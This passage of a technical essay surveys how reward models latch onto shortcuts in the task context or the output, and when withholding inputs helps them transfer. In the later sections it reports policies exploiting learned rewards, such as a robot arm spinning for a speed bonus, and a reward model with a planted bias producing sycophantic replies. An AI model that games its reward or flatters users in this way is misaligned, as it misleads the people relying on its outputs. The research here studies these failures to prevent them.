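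Reward models for general conversation pass the swap test easily. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. Responses scored highest under their own prompts 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. On average, a wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. But a random prompt is usually about a different subject, which makes the mismatch easy to detect. With related prompts that contained a different request, the score dropped by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

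Some of that penalty can come from the prompt alone. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the same bland reply under each prompt, two of the six models still scored the original prompt above three related ones in 43 and 47 percent of cases, against a chance rate of 25 percent. A builder should therefore repeat the swap with a fixed output and subtract any resulting change in score from the measured penalty.

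### Changing one detail

In the mathematics experiments, replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed the smallest model's scores more than swapping the whole question did, especially on GSM8K. The paper takes this as a sign that the model relies on numerical consistency. But a solution that was correct for the old numbers is usually wrong for the new ones, so a good reward model should give it a lower score. The paper reports only the size of the changes, not their direction, so readers can't tell whether the model did this. A completely different question makes the solution just as wrong, so it is odd that swapping the question changed the scores less.

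Reward models look worse in tests where the right answer is known. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. They tested it on pairs of responses where changing the scenario in the prompt changes which response is better. The model failed to switch its preference in 81 percent of cases.

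In one handmade example, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips, and a reply about preparing meals scores 3.06. When the question is changed to how else the user can reduce their environmental impact, the same reply still scores 2.91.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) found a similar weakness in general-purpose language models acting as judges. It gave the judges explicit criteria that sometimes agreed with their own preferences and sometimes conflicted with them. Accuracy was lower when they conflicted than when they agreed, by 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024.

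This kind of test takes more work than a random swap because someone has to confirm that each edit changes which answer is right. For the code scorer, an edit could change the value a function should return, so that a patch that resolved the issue no longer does.

### How much attention the task gets

Dou and colleagues trace these failures to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes at each layer of the network. In their reward model, two markers, one at the start of the context and one at the end, received 60 to 89 percent of the attention, depending on the layer. The context received 5 to 22 percent, which they consider too little, but the response received a similar share, only 6 to 20 percent. Attention is also hard to interpret because the marker at the end of the context can carry information from the text before it.

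They also deleted the context gradually, starting from the beginning. Accuracy on preference pairs fell only from 72.0 to 68.5 percent with 90 percent of the context gone, but dropped to 61.8 percent with 97 percent gone. Deleting that additional 7 percent lowered accuracy almost twice as much as deleting the first 90 percent. They found that the relevant passages tend to come near the end, so the first deletions mostly removed text that mattered little. The model evidently stays fairly accurate without most of the earlier conversation, but this doesn't show that it would stay accurate without the user's latest request.

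The proposed remedy, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the segments of the context that are relevant to the quality of the response. It then adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, one rewarding attention to those segments and the other penalising attention concentrated on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8 to 60.7 percent. An existing method that averages the weights of several reward models gained 1.25 points.

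The improvement looked larger after reinforcement learning. On summarisation, where the context matters a great deal, the policy trained with AttnRM beat the policy trained with the standard reward model in 62 percent of comparisons and lost in 29 percent. All of these experiments used one base model. An accuracy of 60.7 percent on a choice between two responses also leaves most of the problem unsolved.

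### Rewording the task

A reward model should give a patch the same score when only the wording of the issue changes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a language model to write three paraphrases of each prompt. For seven reward models, the choice of paraphrase accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in scores.

That is reassuring, but the test may have been gentle. One language model wrote all the paraphrases, so they may not vary much in style, and the 50 prompts for which it produced no valid paraphrase were longer than the rest. For a code scorer, it would be harder to rewrite an issue in the template and vocabulary of another project. (The same design can test for demographic bias, by changing only what the prompt says about the user.)

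To find interaction shortcuts, the builder needs to score at least two patches per issue, before and after rewording the issue. If the rewording raises both scores equally, it has changed only the part of the score that depends on the issue alone, and the patches keep their ranking. If the gap between the scores changes, the rewording has altered what the model rewards in a patch.

### Why both accuracy figures matter

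Which reward model looks better can depend on whether the figures are within-task or pooled. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses, while another learned only the differences. The version that learned only the differences ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1 percent of pairs correct compared with 75.3 percent for the version that learned both.

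However, when each version picked the top 30 percent of all responses, the one that had also learned the averages chose responses rated 0.12 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale. Its choices were rated higher in all five repetitions. A third version, trained with the averages attached to the wrong prompts, did no better than the one that learned only differences, so the advantage came from matching the right average to each prompt. Which version is better depends on how the scores will be used, and reporting only one of the two figures would hide this.

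### Searching for unknown shortcuts

All of these ablations start from a guess about what to change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the guessing. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then identify which patterns are associated with a particular label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. To test a trained classifier, the builder also has a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, then checks whether the classifier's predictions change.

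The further step makes a large difference. The search selected ten patterns from an inference dataset. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. On film reviews, the search selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", but none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect on predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

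They also ran the search on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of prompts with chosen and rejected responses. They report odds ratios, which are the odds of a label when a pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the Focus part, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the mathematics part, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being chosen. In the safety part, a refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information had an odds ratio of 161. In the precise instruction-following part, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

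Some of these patterns may not be shortcuts. Refusing is often the right response to a request for personal information, much as "terrible" is a fair sign of a bad review. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their list shows only what a model could exploit on the benchmark. The search also misses patterns that a short program can't express, such as topic or style. It would probably miss the difficulty of a software issue too, unless particular words indicated it.

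### Telling the two failures apart

The direction of a score change is a better indicator of the type of failure than the size of the change. The table shows how three kinds of code scorer would treat a patch that resolves its issue.

| Change to the input | Scorer that relies on the issue alone | Scorer that ignores the issue | Sound scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the issue | Score moves, but equally for all patches | No change | Less accurate, unless the patch reveals its purpose |
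| Swap in another issue | Score rises if the new issue looks easier and falls if it looks harder | No change | Score falls |
| Change a key detail | Little change | No change | Score falls |
| Reword the issue | Score may move, but equally for all patches | No change | No change |

None of the reward models in these studies completely ignores the task or relies on it alone. The conversational models' scores change a lot when the prompt is wrong, but much of their tendency to give similar scores to responses to the same prompt remains when the prompt is hidden. The clearest failure is in handling details of the task. Dou and colleagues' model usually kept its old preference after a change of scenario had reversed the right answer, and replacing the prompt with a random one would not have revealed how serious this was.

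A reward model can also fail in both ways at once, by adding a bonus for prompts that look easy while overlooking the one condition that makes an answer wrong. There is less evidence for reliance on the task, partly because these studies did not run the full set of tests on the model most likely to show it, a code scorer trained on pass/fail labels.

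## Why a smaller input can transfer better

If the tests show that a reward model relies on the issue text, the builder can remove that text from its input. Deliberately withholding available information in this way is called *input restriction*. Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner would never need it, but a trained network sometimes does, as a regression with two inputs can show.

### A regression with two inputs

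Suppose the scorer rates how readable a patch is, and hard issues tend to produce messy patches. Let $q$ be true readability, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer gets only a noisy reading of it, $s = q + n$, where the noise $n$ also has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. It also gets the difficulty of the issue, $d$, with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.8 with readability in the training data. Least squares, which picks the weights with the lowest average squared error, has to solve

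$$2w_s - 0.8\,w_d = 1, \qquad -0.8\,w_s + w_d = -0.8,$$

which gives $w_s = 0.265$ and $w_d = -0.588$. The training error is 0.265. With the reading alone, the best weight is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. Difficulty nearly halves the error.

Now freeze the weights and let the correlation change to some other value $\rho$ on new tasks. The two-input model's error becomes

$$E(\rho) = 0.957 + 0.865\,\rho,$$

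while the restricted model's error stays at 0.5. If difficulty no longer tracks readability, the two-input error is 0.957, hardly better than guessing the average every time, which has an error of 1. If the correlation reverses to +0.8, the error is 1.65. The correlation could fade when a stronger agent starts writing tidy patches for hard issues too, and it could reverse with an agent that rushes the easy ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats changes in question difficulty and prompt wording as a kind of shift in their own right, separate from new response styles and new subjects.

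An ideal reasoner would use both inputs and weight them to allow for its uncertainty about the correlation. If it thinks the correlation is equally likely to persist or vanish, the two-input model has an expected error of 0.611, against 0.5 for the restricted one. Weights of 0.457 on the reading and −0.217 on difficulty, chosen with that uncertainty in mind, would reduce the error to 0.457. The best policy is therefore to rely less on difficulty, but ordinary training can't find those weights because its loss doesn't account for the uncertainty.

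Difficulty, the shortcut, gets weight only because the reading is noisy. The example is a special case of a model that Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) solved in closed form in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. With a noise variance of 0.1, the weights on the reading and on difficulty are 0.783 and −0.174. When the variance is 4, they are 0.083 and −0.734. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a deep network learns from limited data act much like measurement noise. If so, a scorer should rely most on context for the qualities it measures least accurately from the output.

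They also tested the idea on text by replacing words with random ones. In film reviews, adding this noise to the words that people had not marked as carrying the sentiment lowered a simple classifier's accuracy on other film reviews by about 10 percent, but raised it by 1.5 percent on Yelp reviews. On natural-language inference, the same treatment lowered accuracy by 6.2 percent on familiar data and by 2.3 to 5.5 percent on unfamiliar data, so the smaller input did less harm on unfamiliar data but did not improve accuracy there.

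Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, constructed tasks in which the true feature predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn, and linear classifiers still used the shortcut. One reason is geometric. Fitting a large group of examples with the true feature takes larger weights than fitting a few exceptions, so a classifier that also uses the shortcut can fit the data with smaller weights. The other reason is that gradient descent puts weight on the shortcut early in training and is slow to remove it.

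### How unstable the correlation has to be

The formula for $E(\rho)$ shows that the two-input model performs better until the correlation weakens from −0.8 to about −0.53, the break-even point. A moderate shift therefore isn't enough to justify withholding an input.

The strongest challenge to smaller inputs comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024). *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* compared predictors on 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Predictors that used every available feature beat those restricted to causal features on all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains. This may be because the non-causal features were stable across the domains and so stayed useful, while several of the supposedly causal ones shifted, as a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), points out. Salaudeen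 (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly derives that benchmarks test reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses or weakens enough.

A non-causal model can do worse than a causal one when the correlation it relies on breaks. In a hypothetical lung cancer example, *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) found that the non-causal model had lower error on familiar data but higher error on new data. Given Nastl and Hardt's result, the builder still needs some reason to expect the link between difficulty and quality to break. A change of agent or a long run of reinforcement learning is a better reason than general caution.

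### Within one task the ranking survives

Every patch for one issue has the same difficulty, so the term $-0.588\,d$ shifts their scores equally and doesn't affect their ranking. Best-of-N therefore picks the same patch with either model, however the correlation changes. Group-relative reinforcement learning, which rewards each output relative to others for the same task, subtracts the shared term.

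The smaller weight on the reading, 0.265, is also correct for comparing patches for equally difficult issues. Readability varies less among these patches (its variance is 0.36 instead of 1), so noise accounts for more of each difference. The additive example is therefore much less worrying than its error figures suggest, at least for a builder who only compares outputs for the same task.

Difficulty does harm when scores for different issues compete, for instance if a pipeline accepts every patch above a fixed score.

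An interaction shortcut can also distort the ranking of responses within a task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, deliberately put one in their training data. Each of their 1,727 prompts contained a question and the user's tentative answer, and 80 percent of the time the preferred response began by telling the user they were right. They trained a standard reward model on a mix of these examples and ordinary preference data, and then trained a policy. For 92.67 percent of test prompts, all 50 sampled responses were sycophantic. The phrase is rewarded only when the user has stated a belief, and comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't cancel a bonus of that kind.

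The ranking can also suffer because the network never learns to extract the information it needs from the output. This effect can't appear in least squares, which solves for the best weights directly. A network is trained in small steps, and what it learns first affects what it learns later.

### Gradient starvation

With pass/fail labels, the gradient on the score for each training example is $p - z$, the predicted probability minus the label. At the start, when every prediction is 50 percent, the gradient has size 0.5 on every example. Suppose the network then learns a shortcut that is right on a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples, and predicts with matching confidence. The gradient's size falls to $\lambda$ on the examples that fit the shortcut and rises to $1-\lambda$ on the exceptions, for an average of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This average is 0.18 when 10 percent of the examples are exceptions,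 but only 0.02 when 1 percent are. The network then has little gradient left to learn from, even if the outputs contain a good signal.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, after showing that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones that are just as informative. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the analysis to two coupled features in a simplified network trained with cross-entropy, and proved that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, also in a simplified analysis, that early in training a network learns a sufficiently strong and frequent shortcut faster than the true feature.

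LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete account in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which a network can't work out from either entry alone. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label on all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy then tends to 100 percent on the ordinary examples and to zero on the exceptions as the strings get longer. This happens even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

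With more exceptions the outlook improves. In simulations, several neurons picked up the real rule later in training, although other neurons went on using the shortcut. A simplified version with one neuron gives the rate at which the real signal grows once the shortcut has settled:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is 0.40 with 10 percent exceptions and 0.09 with 1 percent. The first factor is the average push from before.

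*Gradient Starvation* includes an experiment in which shrinking the input, by removing colour, improved test accuracy. The task, Colored MNIST, is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digits' shapes can predict at most 75 percent of them. Colour matches the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. A network trained on the coloured images scored 91.1 percent on the training set and 23.7 percent on the test set. When trained on grey versions, it scored 73.5 and 73.0 percent.

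This is still a conjecture for reward models. The proofs concern small networks that start from random weights, whereas a language reward model starts with considerable knowledge about code and may need only a weak training signal to use it. The risk should be greatest with pass/fail labels and tasks that agents almost always or almost never solve, because task difficulty then predicts almost every label. Even with pairs from the same task, length or another feature of the output could keep the model from learning the other features.

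### When withholding is safe

Withholding the context loses nothing essential if, given the output, the context says nothing more about true quality:

$$P(q \mid x, y) = P(q \mid y).$$

The condition refers to the output $y$ itself, not to the model's noisy reading of it. In the regression, removing difficulty raised the training error because difficulty added information to that noisy reading. But readability is a property of the patch, so someone who could read the patch perfectly would learn nothing more about its readability from knowing how hard the issue was.

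Transfer needs a further assumption, that what remains will keep its meaning on new tasks. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call a set of inputs invariant if the distribution of the target, given those inputs, is the same in every task. They prove that a predictor using only such a set has the lowest worst-case error over all new tasks that preserve the invariance. The regression shows why. When the correlation is zero, the error for any pair of weights is

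$$(1-w_s)^2 + w_s^2 + w_d^2,$$

and its minimum is 0.5, at $w_s = 0.5$ and $w_d = 0$. Any weight on difficulty therefore leaves at least one possible new task with an error above 0.5.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compared average errors in a linear example, since a worst-case guarantee may seem too cautious. If the shortcut's strength varies between tasks around zero, the restricted predictor has the lower average error too. If it varies around some other value, the restricted predictor has the lower average error only when the variation is large enough. They stress that the builder can check invariance across the training tasks but has to assume it for the next one. For the code scorer, a new agent whose patches are uniformly tidier, or harder to read, would also invalidate the weight of 0.5.

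The condition nearly holds for readability, because misleading names, dead code and tangled logic are visible in the patch. The exceptions are mostly project conventions, such as a ban on a construct most programmers find clear, and the surrounding code often shows those too.

A reward model can't judge whether a code change fixes an issue without seeing the issue. A patch that makes a function return an empty list instead of raising an error is right if the issue is about crashes and wrong if it is about silent failures. In the causal model in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), true reward depends on the query and the answer's relevant attributes, such as factuality. Once those are known, length and formatting add nothing. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) illustrates the same dependence on the query with chat responses. It pairs each of four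 responses in different styles with a request that it suits best. A scorer that never saw the request would rank the four identically every time, so it could put the right one first for only one request in four.

A builder who wants both judgements could therefore train two scorers, and withhold the issue only from the one that rates readability.

### What the output gives away

Removing the issue text still leaves some of its information in the patch. The patch names the files it changes, follows its project's style, and may include a comment with the issue number. Its size also suggests how much work the issue took. *Leakage* occurs when the output reveals the withheld context in this way, which lets the scorer rebuild the shortcut.

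In the regression, suppose the patch reveals difficulty with added noise of variance 1. The scorer's weights are then 0.405 on its reading of quality and −0.238 on the leaked difficulty. Its error is 0.405 in training, 0.632 when the correlation vanishes and 0.858 when it reverses. Withholding still prevents most of the damage, but the leak restores more than a quarter of it.

There is little direct evidence on leakage in reward models, but two findings are consistent with it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that bonuses stayed stable after they hid the prompt, and a network could easily tell one hospital's X-rays from another's. The construction of *RMGAP* is also suggestive, because a language model wrote the matching requests after reading the responses, although a plausible request may not be the original one.

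A builder can measure leakage by training a second model to predict the withheld context, such as the issue's pass rate or its project, from the patch alone. The test should compare patches with the same readability rating. Otherwise the second model would predict that an issue is hard just because its patch is messy, which isn't a flaw in the scorer's input.

Some leaks are easy to remove, for example by stripping comments and replacing file paths, but others are part of the information the scorer needs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that removing irrelevant inputs helped a robot reach a target but not feed a patient, because the shortcut in the feeding task relied on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

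Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove for a class of linear models that removing a spurious feature can make the model more susceptible to other spurious features, and can lower accuracy even when the removed feature is balanced across the labels. A scorer that can no longer use task difficulty may rely more on patch length, so the builder should repeat the ablations after changing the input.

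### Why more data or regularisation may not be enough

The usual remedies for poor generalisation are more data and regularisation (constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), which seem less drastic than withholding information but can leave spurious correlations in place. The weights 0.265 and −0.588 are already what infinite data would give, so more examples from the same source would only estimate them more precisely. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that neither a larger dataset nor a larger model removes spurious correlations from a reward model. Tien and colleagues' robots failed even with more than 50,000 preferences and training that used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping.

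More data can help indirectly if it trains the network to read outputs more accurately. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.1, then when the correlation vanishes the two-input model has an error of 0.139 and the restricted model has an error of 0.091, a far smaller gap than at a variance of 1. More data won't help where the noise comes from something the scorer can't learn to detect.

Weight decay is imprecise because it penalises the shortcut and the signal alike. In the regression, the error after the correlation vanishes is 0.957 without weight decay and 0.71 with the best possible strength, still well above 0.5. The builder wouldn't find that strength by tuning on held-out data from the original source, because the error there is lowest without weight decay.

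Results for neural networks are more mixed. On a toy problem in *Gradient Starvation*, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), longer training and the Adam optimiser all failed to make the network use the second feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found, on a different synthetic problem, that networks trained with Adam relied on the simple shortcut much less than those trained with plain gradient descent. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates reduce reliance on the shortcut, apparently because mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails produce updates large enough to partly undo that reliance.

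The best result comes from penalising the size of the network's output, which discourages the network from growing more confident in a feature it has already learned. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 percent with the colour still visible, close to the 73.0 percent for grey images. However, all the methods in that comparison were tuned with access to the test environment. Without examples in which the correlation breaks, a builder could not have chosen the strength of the penalty, whereas converting the images to grey required only knowing that colour was irrelevant.

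## Evidence from robot control and imitation learning

Robot simulators are useful for testing whether a learned reward transfers better when the reward model has fewer inputs. The inputs are often a short list of named quantities, such as joint angles and distances, so a researcher can remove one and retrain the model. The simulator also computes the true reward, which researchers can use to check whether a policy trained on the learned reward can do the task.

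### Copying an expert

De Haan and colleagues illustrated the effect with the dashboard light and measured it on five simple tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. One set of policies received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a number printed on the screen. The other set received random noise instead or, in the games, the ordinary image. Experts often repeat their actions, so the previous action predicts the next one well. But once the policy is in control, the previous action is its own, so if it has learned to repeat that action, it will also repeat its mistakes.

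All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. But those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the others did but scored lower.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where the extra input was the car's recent path. The network with this history predicted held-out driving better than the one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But when driving the car, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the collision counts varied a lot.

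Their proposed fix doesn't require anyone to know which input is at fault. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off. The network also receives a list of which inputs are on, so it learns a policy for every subset. They then run these policies in the environment and use linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the total reward. On the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, a few dozen runs were enough to find the right inputs. In another version, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. This helped on those two tasks but not on the Atari games.

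The version based on total reward requires the true reward, which a reward model is supposed to replace. It could still be practical where the true reward can be measured for a few dozen runs but not for millions, as with slow software tests.

### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks to look for the same problem in reward models, which score actions rather than copying them as imitation policies do. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on the patient's arm.

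They produced runs of varying quality by replacing between 0 and 100 percent of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They then paired each of the 324 runs with every other and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better, which gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on these preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then trained a policy on its scores for a million steps. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three training runs.

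| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the worse policy received a higher learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher). Reinforcement learning had therefore worked as intended, and the fault was in the learned reward.

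The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun instead of reaching the target. The reward model had learned to rank reaching the target above merely folding the arm. But in the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the model also gave joint speed a small positive weight. No arm in those data spun very fast, so this weight can't have affected test accuracy much. The policy, however, could raise the speed far beyond anything in the data, until the bonus for speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. The policy itself pushed the feature out of range, whereas in the earlier regression the harm came from a change in a correlation that the builder didn't control.

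Reward learning worked better on HalfCheetah, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. With the largest dataset, the reward model scored the better policy well above the worse one, and Tien and colleagues attributed the remaining performance gap to reinforcement learning. But on Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft, a reward model with 94.3 percent test accuracy again produced a bad policy.

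### Removing inputs, and removing too much

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and on the force the arm uses. The reward model received both, along with eight unnecessary inputs: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the two joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all eight improved the policy drastically, and the policy worsened almost in proportion to how many remained. Removing them also improved validation and test accuracy slightly, so held-out accuracy gave a weak indication of the problem. Removal was safe here because the remaining inputs determine the true reward exactly.

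In Feeding, the same treatment did not help, because the shortcut used an input that the reward model needed. The reward should rise as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. The model's input for this was the spoon's position minus the mouth's position along each axis, which can be positive or negative. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving in one direction always brought the spoon closer. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. Deleting the input would have left the model with no direct measure of distance, so the training data needed some runs that overshot the mouth.

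Removing too much information from a reward model can also make the policy fail. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food itself from the Feeding reward model, the policy's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward had no access to this information either, but it succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, so only the reward model needed it.

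The fully informed model did much better in this comparison than in the main experiment, where its policy succeeded 60.3 percent of the time. Results evidently vary between set-ups, but that variation is too small to explain a drop to 4.0 percent.

In the Itch Scratching task, a proper scratch means touching the right spot, at a point some distance from the last contact, without pressing too hard. The reward model had all the positions and forces needed to detect one, but it still failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a yes/no input for whether the robot had just scratched properly. That input nearly supplies the answer, so the result mainly shows that a network can have all the necessary information and still learn something simpler.

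### Label noise and other complications

Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. One judge chose the better run with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model and mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of the pairs. Another skipped any pair in which both runs were poor. In both cases test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. A reward model with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5 percent accuracy trained on less data. Combining noisy labels with irrelevant inputs was particularly damaging.

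A larger network didn't reliably help. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the states it is computed over, to measure how far learned rewards were from the true reward. On states in the training data, the larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the small network's (0.210 against 0.233). On states the policy visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

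Two attempted fixes also failed. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made the problem worse, because the policy learned to exploit the network that computed the penalty. Fifty rounds of new comparisons, using runs from the latest policy, did not fix the problem either. The second failure is more surprising, since new comparisons should expose whatever the policy is exploiting, but Tien and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary.

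Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, come close to a replication in simple grid worlds. In some of their tasks, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so still water predicts success even though the agent could stop anywhere. Whether ordinary preference learning picked the right goal depended partly on luck. On a task with lava to avoid, its average return over five runs was 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. Their own method, which chooses the most informative trajectories and places them in a complete ranking, raised the average to 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97. The experiment confirms the failure, but they did not test whether hiding the water from the reward model would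 prevent it.

### When the reward is a classifier

Adversarial imitation learning gets its reward from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. In effect, the classifier is a reward model trained on pointwise labels ("expert" or "learner") at the same time as the policy.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain why this arrangement makes shortcuts more likely as training goes on. At first the classifier can recognise the expert by its skill. As the learner improves, the difference in skill shrinks, and the classifier has to rely on irrelevant differences.

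In one experiment, a simulated robot had to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations and camera images as input. With no other objects on the table, the policy trained with a standard classifier earned about 165 points out of 200 when the robot's attempts also ended early once they began to look successful. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, the same method earned about 30. The classifier had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. The policy did much better when the robot's attempts started from those same positions, which confirms that the classifier was using them. The classifier also failed to recognise 25 new demonstrations as the expert's.

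The starting positions of the irrelevant blocks are a context-only shortcut, since they are fixed before the robot moves. A classifier that relies on them gives the robot a low score whatever it does, so the robot can't learn from the score. The classifier still needs the image to find the red block, so the input can't be removed. Żołna and colleagues instead collected the first ten frames of each demonstration and each attempt, before the expert or the robot had done anything useful. If the classifier could tell the two apart better than chance on these frames, they reversed its loss there, which trained it to stop using whatever features it was relying on. Their policy scored about 180 points with the irrelevant blocks present and about 155 with them absent. With the blocks present, it scored only about 10 points unless they also randomly distorted the training images.

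A less targeted approach is to limit how much information the classifier receives, which does not require anyone to identify the irrelevant features. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) passes each observation through a noisy intermediate layer and caps the average amount of information that gets through at less than the one bit needed to separate expert from learner perfectly. When a simulated human figure imitated recorded movements, the cap reduced the average joint error from 0.74 to 0.36 radians for a backflip and from 1.31 to 0.40 for a dance. For running, which was already easy to imitate, the error fell only from 0.17 to 0.13.

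Peng and colleagues also tested transfer by learning a reward in one maze and using it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In the harder of two mazes, the standard method scored −0.2, the capped one 74.0 and the expert 153.2. But with the noisy layer and no cap, the method still scored 62.3, and the standard deviations were above 30, so the cap itself may have contributed little. Adding a penalty on steep changes in the classifier's output raised the score to 156.5, but the penalty did not help without the noisy layer.

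A cap on information also doesn't distinguish relevant information from irrelevant information. It should tend to keep whatever best predicts the label, which could be the shortcut. Żołna and colleagues object to general-purpose regularisation on similar grounds, since a classifier that can locate the red block can also locate the other blocks.

### Recent robot reward models

The problem persists in newer methods. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of simulated runs in which a robot handles the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The preferred run was always the one with the larger cube, which was always red in the picking task. When they swapped the colours, accuracy on that task fell from 98 to 54 percent for a model that received numerical descriptions of the scene. For a model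 that received images, it fell from 83 to 17 percent, so that model usually preferred the wrong cube.

Training one image model on two tasks did not help with picking, even though the larger cube was blue in the other task, and accuracy after the swap was still 17 percent. This looks like an interaction shortcut, in which the name of the task determines which colour the model rewards. Pairing did not prevent it because each pair came from within a single task. With four tasks, accuracy rose to 53 percent.

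To address this, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues record a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space, and an extra loss makes the preference depend on that direction alone. With images and four tasks, accuracy after the colour swap reached 96 percent, and policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often. With numerical inputs and two tasks, accuracy reached 78 percent with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. All of these tests used simulation and automatically generated preferences and reasons.

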